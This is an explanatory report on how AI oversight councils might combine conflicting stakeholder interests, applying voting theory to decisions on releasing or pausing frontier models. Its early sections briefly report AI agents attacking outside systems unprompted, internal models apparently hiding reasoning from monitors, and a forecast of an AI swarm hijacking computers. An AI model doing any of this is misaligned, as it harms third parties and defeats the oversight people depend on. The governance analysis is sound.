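# How conflicting stakeholder interests are combined in oversight decisions about powerful AI

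## The decisions, the stakeholders and the parts of a decision rule

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. An oversight decision is a decision to permit, restrict, pause or stop the training, release or use of a powerful AI system, or to set the conditions for doing so. Executives make most of these decisions today, but the consequences also affect governments, workers and people who have never used a chatbot, and these groups want different things. Ways to combine their competing views into one decision include ordinary votes, weighted votes, councils with seats for particular groups, and assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. Any of these methods can fail, either by producing no decision or by producing the one that a single interest wanted from the start.

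In September 2026 this became a public argument. On 12 September the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. President Trump disagreed and warned that the United States could not give up its lead over China, as Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported. Beijing called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing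 and perhaps an international oversight body, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wanted a global citizens' assembly, in which people picked by lottery hear evidence and deliberate before they recommend or decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a race is dangerous but asked why the companies in it should set the pace.

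### The decisions

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run and then, for as long as it lasts, whether to continue it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, would require structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would review the documents, and any one of them could stop the run. If nobody acknowledged a serious safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

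The next decision is about release, and it is rarely a yes or no. A developer can open a model to everyone, offer it to selected customers, switch off some of its abilities or keep it in house. The procedure in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is to reassess the risk once the safeguards are in place, add more safeguards if the risk is still too high, and halt the release or recall the model if that fails. Even a model that stays in house needs a decision, since the developer can use it to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a model this way, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

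Someone has to decide when to resume after a pause, though this decision gets less attention than the decision to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety rules, quotes a promise to pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". It also quotes a clause that leaves the final word on deployment to a company's "Executive Officers (or their delegates)". Under rules like these, the company publishes the condition for going ahead, but its own employees judge whether it has been met.

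All of these decisions depend on the choice of a risk threshold, the level of danger or capability at which a restriction begins. ("Threshold" alone means the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass.) Choosing a risk threshold and judging whether a model has crossed it are separate decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply the mathematics of voting to AI development. They argue that a group should agree on the measures and limits before development starts, but may have to decide again at the end because test results can be unclear and the original wording may leave room for interpretation. There is no agreed limit so far. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has proposed basing one partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, but that its chief scientist concedes the figure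 is hard to compare between companies.

### Who gains and who loses

A stakeholder is any person or group that an oversight decision affects, whether or not it has a financial interest. Bachmann and colleagues use the word just as broadly and include the public at large. They leave the developer out of their formal model, reasoning that it already has control. The developer still belongs on the list of stakeholders because it may well have a seat on a council (any body whose members together make or advise on an oversight decision).

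Developers gain revenue and a lead over their rivals by going ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what the others do meanwhile. OpenAI said that its pause in September hurt it competitively. Landemore and Tang liken the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters who stay together catch a stag, but each is tempted to chase a hare if he suspects that the others will. On that view, every developer would prefer a shared slowdown to a race if it could trust the others to slow down too. The developers do not agree on the terms, though. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found varied proposals without clear rules.

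Staff have a financial stake in AI companies and are closest to the danger. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing the news site Axios, reports that some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI would restrict access to the strongest models, while others doubt that training should continue until safety methods improve. Investors are divided too. The fund manager Michael Burry called the talk of a slowdown self-serving because it would protect the companies already in front. If he is right, a pause could benefit shareholders in a leading developer while ruining shareholders in its challenger.

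The host government, where the developer is based, gains military and economic strength if the developer moves fast, but takes the blame if it is reckless. Other governments face much of the same risk but have no authority over the company, which helps to explain why 21 of them signed a joint call for testing. A rival government also worries that a limit will bind it and not its competitor.

Users benefit from the tools, and they lose when a restriction takes away something useful or leaves them with a single supplier. Workers may lose their jobs to a system they never chose to use; Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" as a risk alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. The last group is people who have no dealings with the developer but are exposed to accidents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers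 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast and nobody has measured it, but the people who would be harmed did not agree to the risk. Delay would also harm some of them. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and patients in that position have an interest in speed even if they never use an AI model.

### Facts, interests and values

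When two members of a council disagree about a release, they may be disagreeing about quite different things.

Members of an oversight body may disagree about facts, such as whether a model can break into a bank unaided or whether its safeguards hold. Sources who spoke to Axios said that some internal models showed signs of hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them, and whether they do is also a question of fact. Bargaining can't settle these disagreements, because the midpoint between a true estimate and a false one is also false. Better testing by people with no stake in the answer helps, as does a way to pool the judgments of members who have examined the evidence separately.

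Stakeholders may agree on the facts and still have opposed interests. A six-week delay reduces the developer's sales but does no harm to a hospital's security team. Such conflicts can sensibly be handled through bargaining, compensation, rules that keep a member from voting on its own case, and guarantees that rivals will wait too. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for common rules so that rivals will also wait. The stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too, also suggests that some conflicts of interest rest on mistrust and would shrink if each side could check on the other.

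Stakeholders may also differ in their values. Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that most people would refuse that trade and that nobody elected him to make it. She cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The poll supports her first claim less than it appears to, because people can favour a pause and still accept some harm in exchange for the benefits. Her point that nobody elected Altman doesn't depend on the poll. Tests can't determine how much harm a given benefit justifies, so technical expertise gives nobody a special claim to decide. The usual methods are voting and deliberation among those who will live with the outcome.

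Real arguments mix facts, values and interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The first is a factual claim and the second is a value judgment, and his company would lose by stopping. Burry takes a statement about danger as a statement about market share. A rough way to sort the disagreements is to ask a member what would change their vote. If a test result would, the dispute is about facts, and if a guarantee or a payment would, it is about interests.

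### The parts of a decision rule

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and tests leave some doubt about whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. A council of nine must choose between release (to everyone), limited release (to vetted organisations) and hold (keeping the model in house). The members' rankings below are invented, and real groups are more divided than this.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
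|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, investors, users, host government (4) | Release | Limited release | Hold |
| Staff, an independent scientist (2) | Limited release | Hold | Release |
| Other governments, workers, people exposed to accidents (3) | Hold | Limited release | Release |

What the council decides depends on its decision rule, and the rule has several parts.

One part of a decision rule is **who sits** on the deciding body. Governments or companies can appoint the members, groups can elect them, or organisers can choose them by lottery (sortition), usually with adjustments so that they match the population. If the council above gave the users' seat to a second worker who ranks the options as the first does, the bloc for release would shrink from four to three.

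**How much each vote counts.** Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system may affect some stakeholders far more than others, and that those less affected have a weaker claim to an equal vote. They would also leave the choice of weights to a democratic procedure, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. If the developer and the investors get two votes each, the four members who want release hold six of the eleven votes. As long as those four vote together, the other five members never change a result, although they hold five votes. A member's voting power, meaning how often the member's vote changes the result, can therefore differ greatly from the member's share of the votes.

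A decision rule sets **how much support a proposal needs**, which can be a simple majority, two thirds or everyone. Some bodies require a double majority, such as a majority of member states and a majority of the people who live in them. A veto lets one member or bloc stop a proposal alone, and OpenAI's guidelines would give one to each senior reviewer. The United States Congress combines several of these devices. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says an AI law first needs 60 of 100 Senate votes, because a minority can otherwise block it by filibuster. The president can then veto the law, and Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to override the veto. Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but 67 are not, at least for a law with much force.

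**Who sets the agenda.** The chair of the nine-member council can make any of the three options win without any member changing their preferences. If the chair asks only for first choices, release wins with four votes, against three and two for the other options. If the chair offers only release or hold, hold wins by five to four. If the chair includes limited release and has members compare the options in pairs, limited release beats release by five to four and hold by six to three.

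The **default outcome** is what happens if nothing passes, and people who design councils tend to give it too little thought. Suppose the same nine members vote under two different defaults, with six votes needed to pass a proposal. If the model stays in house until the council agrees otherwise, limited release passes with exactly six votes. If the developer may release the model unless the council stops it, limited release and hold get five votes each, both fail, and the model is released to everyone. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. The default matters more when a council is slow, because it applies while the members are still talking.

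One part of a decision rule is **whether the result binds the developer**. If the developer is free to ignore a council, the council's decisions may change nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and report what they find. Amodei named METR as an example of such an evaluator, but Karpf quotes a critic who says that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. In November Amodei went further and asked for public agencies or licensed third parties with the power to block training or release. Advice can still have influence when it is public and embarrassing to refuse, but the recipient decides how much.

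### Deadlock and capture

Deadlock is a failure to decide when most members prefer some available option to the default outcome. When the developer could release by default, the nine members were deadlocked because five of them wanted limited release and could not get it. If five had preferred release to every other option, failing to decide would not have been deadlock, because the majority would have got what it wanted.

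A council is captured when its membership, money, information or agenda is used to steer it towards one interest and against its founding purpose. An interest that wins a fair vote has not captured the council. Karpf describes how evaluators who work in the developer's office might be captured. Either the industry pays them salaries like those of its own engineers, or they earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk and eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. His argument is based on incentives, and he gives no example of an AI evaluator who softened a finding. Landemore and Tang worry that, whatever evaluators earn, they cannot reassure a rival if the developers engage them and write the risk thresholds they use.

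Raising the threshold reduces one of the two dangers but increases the other, because it makes it harder for one interest to push a proposal through and easier for a minority to block one. An interest that already favors the default only needs to block. If release is the default and the threshold is six, the developer's side never has to win a vote as long as four members vote against every proposal.

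### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems and models show what must follow from a rule if members behave as assumed, but real members may not. Experiments let researchers change one part of a rule and observe how people respond, though usually with little at stake. Surveys record what the public wants before anyone has explained the issue. A deliberative poll questions a random sample before and after briefing and discussion to measure how far their views move. Neither method shows whether the people in charge would act on the results. The records of company boards, regulators and international bodies come from decisions involving real money and power, but there are few such cases, they differ in many ways at once, and researchers can't rerun them under a different rule.

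## What voting theory proves about combining preferences and judgments

Voting theory, or social choice theory, is the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's rankings, votes or judgments into one decision. Its theorems apply to a council on AI as much as to a parliament, if the members and options fit the assumptions. When the nine-member council had to choose between release, limited release and hold, limited release beat each of the other options in a head-to-head vote, but with slightly different rankings, no option would have beaten both of the others.

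### Majority cycles

Let the nine members now form three blocs of three, again with invented rankings.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Limited release | Hold |
| B | Limited release | Hold | Release |
| C | Hold | Release | Limited release |

A foreign government could easily share Bloc C's preference for the model being in everyone's hands rather than a few. It would like the model to stay in house, but if outsiders are going to have it, it would want its own firms to have it too, not just organisations that the host government has vetted.

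Blocs A and C prefer release to limited release, A and B prefer limited release to hold, and B and C prefer hold to release. Every option therefore loses to another by two blocs to one. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The council's majority preferences are inconsistent even though each bloc's ranking is consistent.

In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes picks the winner. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between release and limited release, release wins and then loses to hold. If it is between limited release and hold, limited release wins and then loses to release. If it is between hold and release, hold wins and then loses to limited release.

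Even if every bloc thinks ahead and votes tactically, the chair can still determine the outcome, because each of the three options wins under one of the three voting orders. If the opening vote is between release and limited release, bloc A foresees that release would then lose to hold, its last choice. It therefore votes for limited release, which goes on to beat hold. A chair who wants hold can instead open with limited release against hold. Bloc B then votes for hold, because limited release would lose to release in the next vote.

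With three members, three options and no ties, 12 of the 216 possible sets of ballots produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this share grows with the number of members and options if all rankings are equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Real members' rankings are not random, so the share is a poor forecast of how often a real council will face a cycle.

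### When the options lie on a line

If bloc C ranks hold first, limited release second and release last, the cycle disappears. Limited release now beats release with the votes of B and C and beats hold with the votes of A and B, so it wins regardless of the order in which the chair takes the votes.

The new rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line, here from most to least permissive, so that each member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of members and single-peaked rankings, majority voting between pairs of options never cycles. The winner is the favourite of the median member, who has as many members on one side as on the other. In the original council, four members favoured release, two limited release and three hold, so the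 median member, the fifth of nine, favoured limited release.

Amartya Sen later showed that a looser condition is enough. For any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. A chair can check this quickly. The cycle didn't meet the condition, because every option came first, second and last for somebody. After C's change the condition is met, because nobody ranks limited release last.

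Single-peaked rankings are plausible when the options differ in one respect, such as how many people get the model. Bloc C's original ranking didn't fit because C cared about both danger and who would gain an advantage. Discussion may help if it leads members to agree on what they disagree about, even if they still disagree. Results from deliberative polls are consistent with this, but the idea needs more empirical work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An easier way to get single-peaked rankings is to offer only options that differ in one respect, which leaves C's other concern off the ballot.

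### Two options: May's theorem

Cycles need at least three options. With two, simple majority voting has a strong claim, because the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule with all of these properties:

- It gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- All members count equally, so that if two members swapped ballots the result would stay the same (anonymity).
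- Both options count equally, so that if every member switched sides the result would switch too (neutrality).
- Extra votes for an option never hurt it, and they break a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness).

A council can still choose a rule other than majority rule, but by May's theorem it must then give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. If release needs six votes out of nine and the model otherwise stays in house, the rule is not neutral, because it favors holding the model. Criminal courts similarly favor acquittal when they presume innocence, and a council may have as good a reason to favor holding if a wrongful release would do more damage than a wrongful delay. Giving extra votes to the members most affected would violate anonymity.

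Someone has to narrow the options to two before May's theorem applies, and its conditions don't limit how they do it. The chair of the original council could get "hold" passed by a fair majority vote just by leaving "limited release" off the ballot.

### Three or more options: Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine group members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting five conditions, each of which seems modest.

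- The rule works whatever rankings the members hold.
- The result is a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference between two options always becomes the group's preference.

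Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting in pairs meets every condition except the ban on cycles.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can accept every possible set of rankings and also meet the other four conditions, so a council that uses rankings has to decide which condition to give up. If the members' rankings happen to be single-peaked, majority voting works. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use more than rankings, such as scores for how good each option is. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far, at least for a council, when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

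One way around Arrow's theorem is to require consistency in the group's strict preferences but not in its ties. Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this makes possible are all oligarchies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. In an oligarchy, some group of members gets its way whenever it is unanimous, and each of them can stop the council from preferring an option that he or she opposes. An oversight council that adopted such a rule would avoid the risk of cycles but give those members vetoes.

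Most familiar voting methods give up independence instead. Under these methods, the choice between two options can depend on what members think of a third, and different methods use that information differently. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Here are the ballots, with the options renamed to fit the council.

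| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Release | Limited release | Hold |
| 4 | Release | Hold | Limited release |
| 9 | Limited release | Hold | Release |
| 4 | Hold | Release | Limited release |
| 2 | Hold | Limited release | Release |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and hold wins with 25 points to 24 for limited release and 20 for release. Instant-runoff voting removes hold, which has the fewest first places, and passes its ballots to those voters' next choices. Release then beats limited release by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. The results form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest majority, which leaves limited release on top.

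None of these results is a mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* suggests that no single method is best in all situations. But a council that picks a method after seeing the ballots is effectively picking the winner, so it should settle the method beforehand.

How the options are listed can also change the result. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. Someone then lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options. If the 52% split evenly between the floors and only first choices count, the Indian restaurant wins. A developer could similarly split a council's votes for limited release by proposing release to 50 organisations and release to 60 as separate options. Some voting rules are immune to such near-copies, known as clones, but counting first choices and the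 Borda count are not.

### Votes that misstate what members want

In the original council, release won the count of first choices with only four of the nine votes. The three members who favoured hold and the two who favoured limited release all liked release least. If the three had voted for limited release, it would have won by five to four. Hold would have won by the same margin if the two had voted for it. But if both groups had switched at once, limited release would have had three votes and hold two, and release would still have won with four.

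Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule can completely remove the temptation to submit a false ranking. If a rule accepts all possible rankings, always names exactly one winner and lets at least three different options win, then either it has a dictator or a member can sometimes get a better result by ranking the options falsely.

The theorem doesn't show that members will lie, or that they will often have a chance to. To gain by lying, a member needs a good idea of how the others will vote, and under some rules it is very hard to calculate which false ranking would help. These obstacles protect large elections better than they protect a council of nine people who have been debating for two days. Some tactical voting is also fairly innocent. The philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees see nothing wrong with voting for a compromise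 that you prefer to the likely winner.

Voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences in two well-known cases. One is a majority vote between only two options, although members may still try to manipulate which two are put to the vote. The other is choosing the median when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. This makes the median useful for a council that has to agree on a number. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate a chatbot's answer at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5. If the person who thinks it deserves a 3 reports a 0, the average drops to 4, closer to what that person wanted. The median is 6 either way, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating.

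For the same reason, Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based rules for choosing the numerical limits that a finished system must meet. Suppose five members of a council propose that a developer wait 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days before a release. The average is 42 days and the median is 30. If the most cautious member asks for 365 days instead of 90, the average rises to 97 but the median stays at 30, so that member gains nothing by exaggerating. A developer or a government can still change the median by choosing who sits on the council. Adding two members who want to wait at least 60 days, for example, would raise it to 60.

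A council also has to choose what to measure. Bachmann and colleagues treat this as multi-winner voting, in which voters select a set of options instead of one. This method can give different groups a fair share of the selected tests. Bachmann and colleagues know of no existing work on choosing the tests and the limits together, a gap that matters because how strict a limit someone wants depends on the test.

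### Quadratic voting and strength of preference

A ranking doesn't show whether a member mildly prefers hold or thinks release would be a catastrophe. Arrow left this information out on purpose because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Quadratic voting lets members express strength by giving each of them a budget of credits to spread over several proposals. Casting *n* votes on one proposal takes *n*² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9.

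If every vote used the same number of credits, a member would put the whole budget into whatever mattered most. Under the quadratic rule, *n* votes use *n*² credits, so each additional vote uses more than the one before, and members stop at different points. Let *v* be the value of winning to a member, in credits, and let each extra vote raise the chance of winning by the same small amount *p*. The member's expected gain from *n* votes, minus the credits used, is *pvn* − *n*², which is greatest when *n* = *pv*/2. The number of votes is therefore proportional to how much the member cares. If five members mildly prefer release and cast one vote each, while four strongly prefer hold and cast two each, hold wins by eight to five. An ordinary majority vote would choose release by five to four.

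This calculation assumes that *p* is the same for everyone and for every vote, which may be roughly true in a large electorate. But members of a council of nine can often guess the tally, and one who expects to be a single vote short has a reason to pay far more than the issue is worth to her.

Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to collusion. A member who wants four votes must spend 16 credits, but four allies who cast one vote each spend only 4 in total. A group of *k* members who share *n* votes equally spends *n*²/*k* credits. A developer with several friendly members on a council can therefore gain influence for fewer credits by spreading votes among them. So can anyone who registers several times under different names. Conitzer and colleagues say that resistance to such false names matters in online votes but hardly at all when people raise their hands in a room.

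Quadratic voting also favors members with larger budgets. A budget of 100 credits buys ten votes on one proposal and 10,000 credits buy 100, so the quadratic price reduces a hundredfold advantage to a tenfold one. That is still a large advantage if members pay with real money. Giving members equal budgets of credits that nobody can buy or trade avoids this, but then the votes show only how a member's concerns compare with each other. A worker who stands to lose a great deal from every proposal gets no more credits than a member to whom none of them matters much.

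### Questions of fact

Votes can also combine judgments about facts, where there is a right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority is likely to find it. Each member must be more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors must be independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all members are also equally reliable, the majority is more reliable than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

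If nine members are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 73% of the time. With 101 members, the figure is about 98%. But if each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because an impressive demonstration has misled them, the majority is right 27% of the time, and adding members would lower that figure further.

A council that relies on the developer's own tests doesn't meet the independence condition. Suppose those tests point to the right answer 60% of the time, and each member either follows them or forms a separate judgment that is also right 60% of the time.

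| How often each member follows the developer's tests | How often the majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
| Never | 73% |
| A quarter of the time | 69% |
| Half of the time | 63% |
| Always | 60% |

Each member is right 60% of the time in every row, but the benefit of having nine of them shrinks from 13 percentage points to nothing as members follow the tests more often. When they follow the tests half of the time, the majority is right in about 98% of the cases where the tests are right, but in only about 10% of those where the tests are wrong. Adding members would not help. A council of thousands who followed the tests half of the time would be right in about 60% of cases, because it would almost always be wrong when the tests were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same limit in more general models, where even a huge jury can be no more reliable than the evidence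 its members share.

Independent evidence helps more than extra members do. If three groups of three members each followed a different testing team, and each team was right 60% of the time with independent errors, the majority would be right about 65% of the time. Better evidence helps even more, since nine people who all follow one test that is right 90% of the time will do better than nine who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. But the developer may be the only one who can tell whether its tests are that accurate, and it gains from errors in one direction.

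Members who all want the right answer may still have a reason to vote against their own judgment. Suppose release needs a unanimous vote, and one member privately doubts that the model is safe. Her vote matters only if the other eight all vote for release. In that case, eight people have apparently concluded that the model is safe, which may be better evidence than her own doubts, so she votes for release too. If several members reason this way, the council can approve a model that many of them separately thought unsafe. Requiring unanimity can therefore hide useful doubts on a question of fact, even though it seems like the most careful rule.

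### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Oversight decisions often depend on several findings. Suppose a council of three may permit a release only if the developer's risk assessment is sound and its safeguards are sufficient.

| | Is the assessment sound? | Do the safeguards suffice? | Permit release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
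| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council's conclusions are inconsistent even though each member's opinions are consistent. It finds the assessment sound and the safeguards sufficient, but refuses the release that these findings were supposed to justify. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, on linked questions like these, no rule can accept every consistent set of opinions, give all members equal weight, handle each question in the same way and always return consistent answers.

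The council can vote on the two findings and let the verdict follow, which permits the release, or it can vote on the verdict directly, which blocks it. The direct vote is never more permissive than voting on the findings. Anyone who votes for release must accept both findings, so a majority for release guarantees a majority for each finding, but the reverse doesn't hold. The gap between the two methods can widen as more conditions are added. If there are three conditions and a different fifth of the members rejects each one, every condition passes with 80% support, although only 40% of the members believe the developer has met all three.

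A developer therefore has an obvious reason to prefer separate votes, and there are respectable reasons too. If the council above says only "no", the developer can't find out what to repair, because a majority is satisfied with the assessment and a majority is satisfied with the safeguards. Which procedure is better depends on whether a mistaken release or an unexplained refusal does more harm.

### Social choice applied to AI, and an objection

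Most work that brings voting theory to AI is about how a model should behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. When people disagree, the usual method combines their choices without anyone having chosen a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard versions amount to a Borda count, which is vulnerable to clones: adding near-identical options can change the result. They propose that a jury rank the answers and that developers combine the rankings under an explicit rule before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later research, including proofs of when training methods violate properties that a fair voting rule should have.

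Conitzer and colleagues think the same theory could help settle "which systems we build in the first place". Bachmann and colleagues take up that suggestion and look for collective choices at each stage of development, starting with whether anyone should build a system for a given purpose. They also treat the finished system as a voting rule that takes a request and stakeholders' stated preferences and returns an answer. An auditor could then measure how often stakeholders get a worse answer by stating their preferences than by staying silent. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it on a real system or with real stakeholders.

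One idea from voting theory, proportionality across decisions, would suit a council that meets regularly. If the same five members outvote the same four on ten decisions in a row, each vote may be fair, but the four never get what they want. Under a proportional standard, a group with 40% of the membership should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. This standard would make little sense for questions of fact, because giving a minority its share of decisions doesn't make it right about whether a safeguard works.

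Other researchers object that governance involves more than aggregation. According to Bachmann and colleagues, these critics stress continuing oversight, legitimacy and representation, and argue that people's values change as they deliberate. Bachmann and colleagues largely agree, presenting voting theory as a tool for analysis and accepting that it cannot replace the work of finding marginalised groups and giving them power.

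The objection has force because the theorems assume so much. Arrow's problem arises only after someone has fixed the people and the options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A developer could appoint all nine members of a council, leave the option of holding the release off the ballot, and still run a vote that satisfies all of May's conditions. Rankings also omit morally relevant facts. Taking money from a rich man to help a poor one can produce the same pair of preferences as taking it from the poor man to help the rich one, since each would rather have more for himself. Likewise, a minority's ballots against a release would look the same whether it faced a slightly worse product or a serious danger.

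Deliberation may persuade bloc C to rank limited release above release, which would remove the cycle. But if C listens carefully and still ranks limited release last, the theorems still apply. The council then has to vote, and the order of votes the chair chooses decides the outcome.

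## How seats, weights and thresholds turn into power

A chair who sets the order of the votes has power that a membership list doesn't show. Weights and thresholds can also create power that is hard to see.

### Measuring voting power

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A can pass a proposal with the help of either B or C, but B and C together have only 50 votes and can't pass one without A. B's 49 votes therefore give it no more power than C's single vote.

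The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power by counting the combinations of members that can pass a proposal but could no longer do so if that member left.

| Combination that passes | Votes | Members who could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A could break three combinations, and B and C one each. The Banzhaf shares are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

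Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954, based on every possible order in which members could join a proposal one at a time. A member's share is the fraction of orders in which that member's votes are the ones that first bring the total up to the threshold. In the example, A does this in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the Shapley-Shubik shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

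A small change in the threshold can shift power substantially. If a proposal needs 52 votes instead of 51, A and C together fall one vote short, so C never makes a difference. A and B then each have half the power on both indices.

John Banzhaf used his index in 1965 to attack the voting system of the board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. He took the threshold to be 16, which would let any two of the three largest members pass a proposal and leave the other three with no power. But the real threshold was apparently 19. At that threshold, the member with 3 votes has 18% of the power, the same as the member with 7, and the two smallest have 2% each.

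Both indices are calculated from the voting rule alone, without regard to how particular members tend to vote. Banzhaf treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, and Shapley and Shubik treat every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely. If A and B always agree, C's vote never matters, whatever power the indices assign to C. The indices are still a better measure of power than vote shares when nobody knows which members will vote together. In an experiment reported in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, people with different blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms, and two standard indices matched the power that the researchers measured, while vote shares did not. The researchers designed the experiment to exclude most other political forces, such as party loyalty, which would be present in a real council.

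### Population and the square-root rule

If countries send delegates to a council on AI, how many votes should a large country get? Lionel Penrose, who invented the Banzhaf measure in 1946, wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. A citizen's vote decides the outcome only if it tips the national result and the country's delegate then tips the council's.

If *n* citizens vote independently and each is equally likely to say yes or no, one citizen tips the national result only when the others split evenly. The chance of that is about √(2/(π*n*)), or 1 in 1,250 in a country of a million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each is only ten times less likely to tip the national result. For citizens of both countries to have equal influence, the larger country's delegate therefore needs ten times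 as much power in the council. A delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the population.

Based on 2005 population figures, a world council with square-root weights would have given China 5% of the votes for 20% of the world's people, and the United States 2.4% of the votes for 4.6% of the people.

Square-root weights don't guarantee square-root power, as the example of A, B and C shows. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains that a suitable threshold can bring members' power close to their weights. One calculation put this threshold at about 62% for a European Union of 27 members. Experts have proposed thresholds between 60% and 74% for such systems, according to *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*. Grimmett (2018) argues in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* that politicians should choose the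 threshold with advice from theorists. One reason to agree is that the threshold also determines how easily proposals pass.

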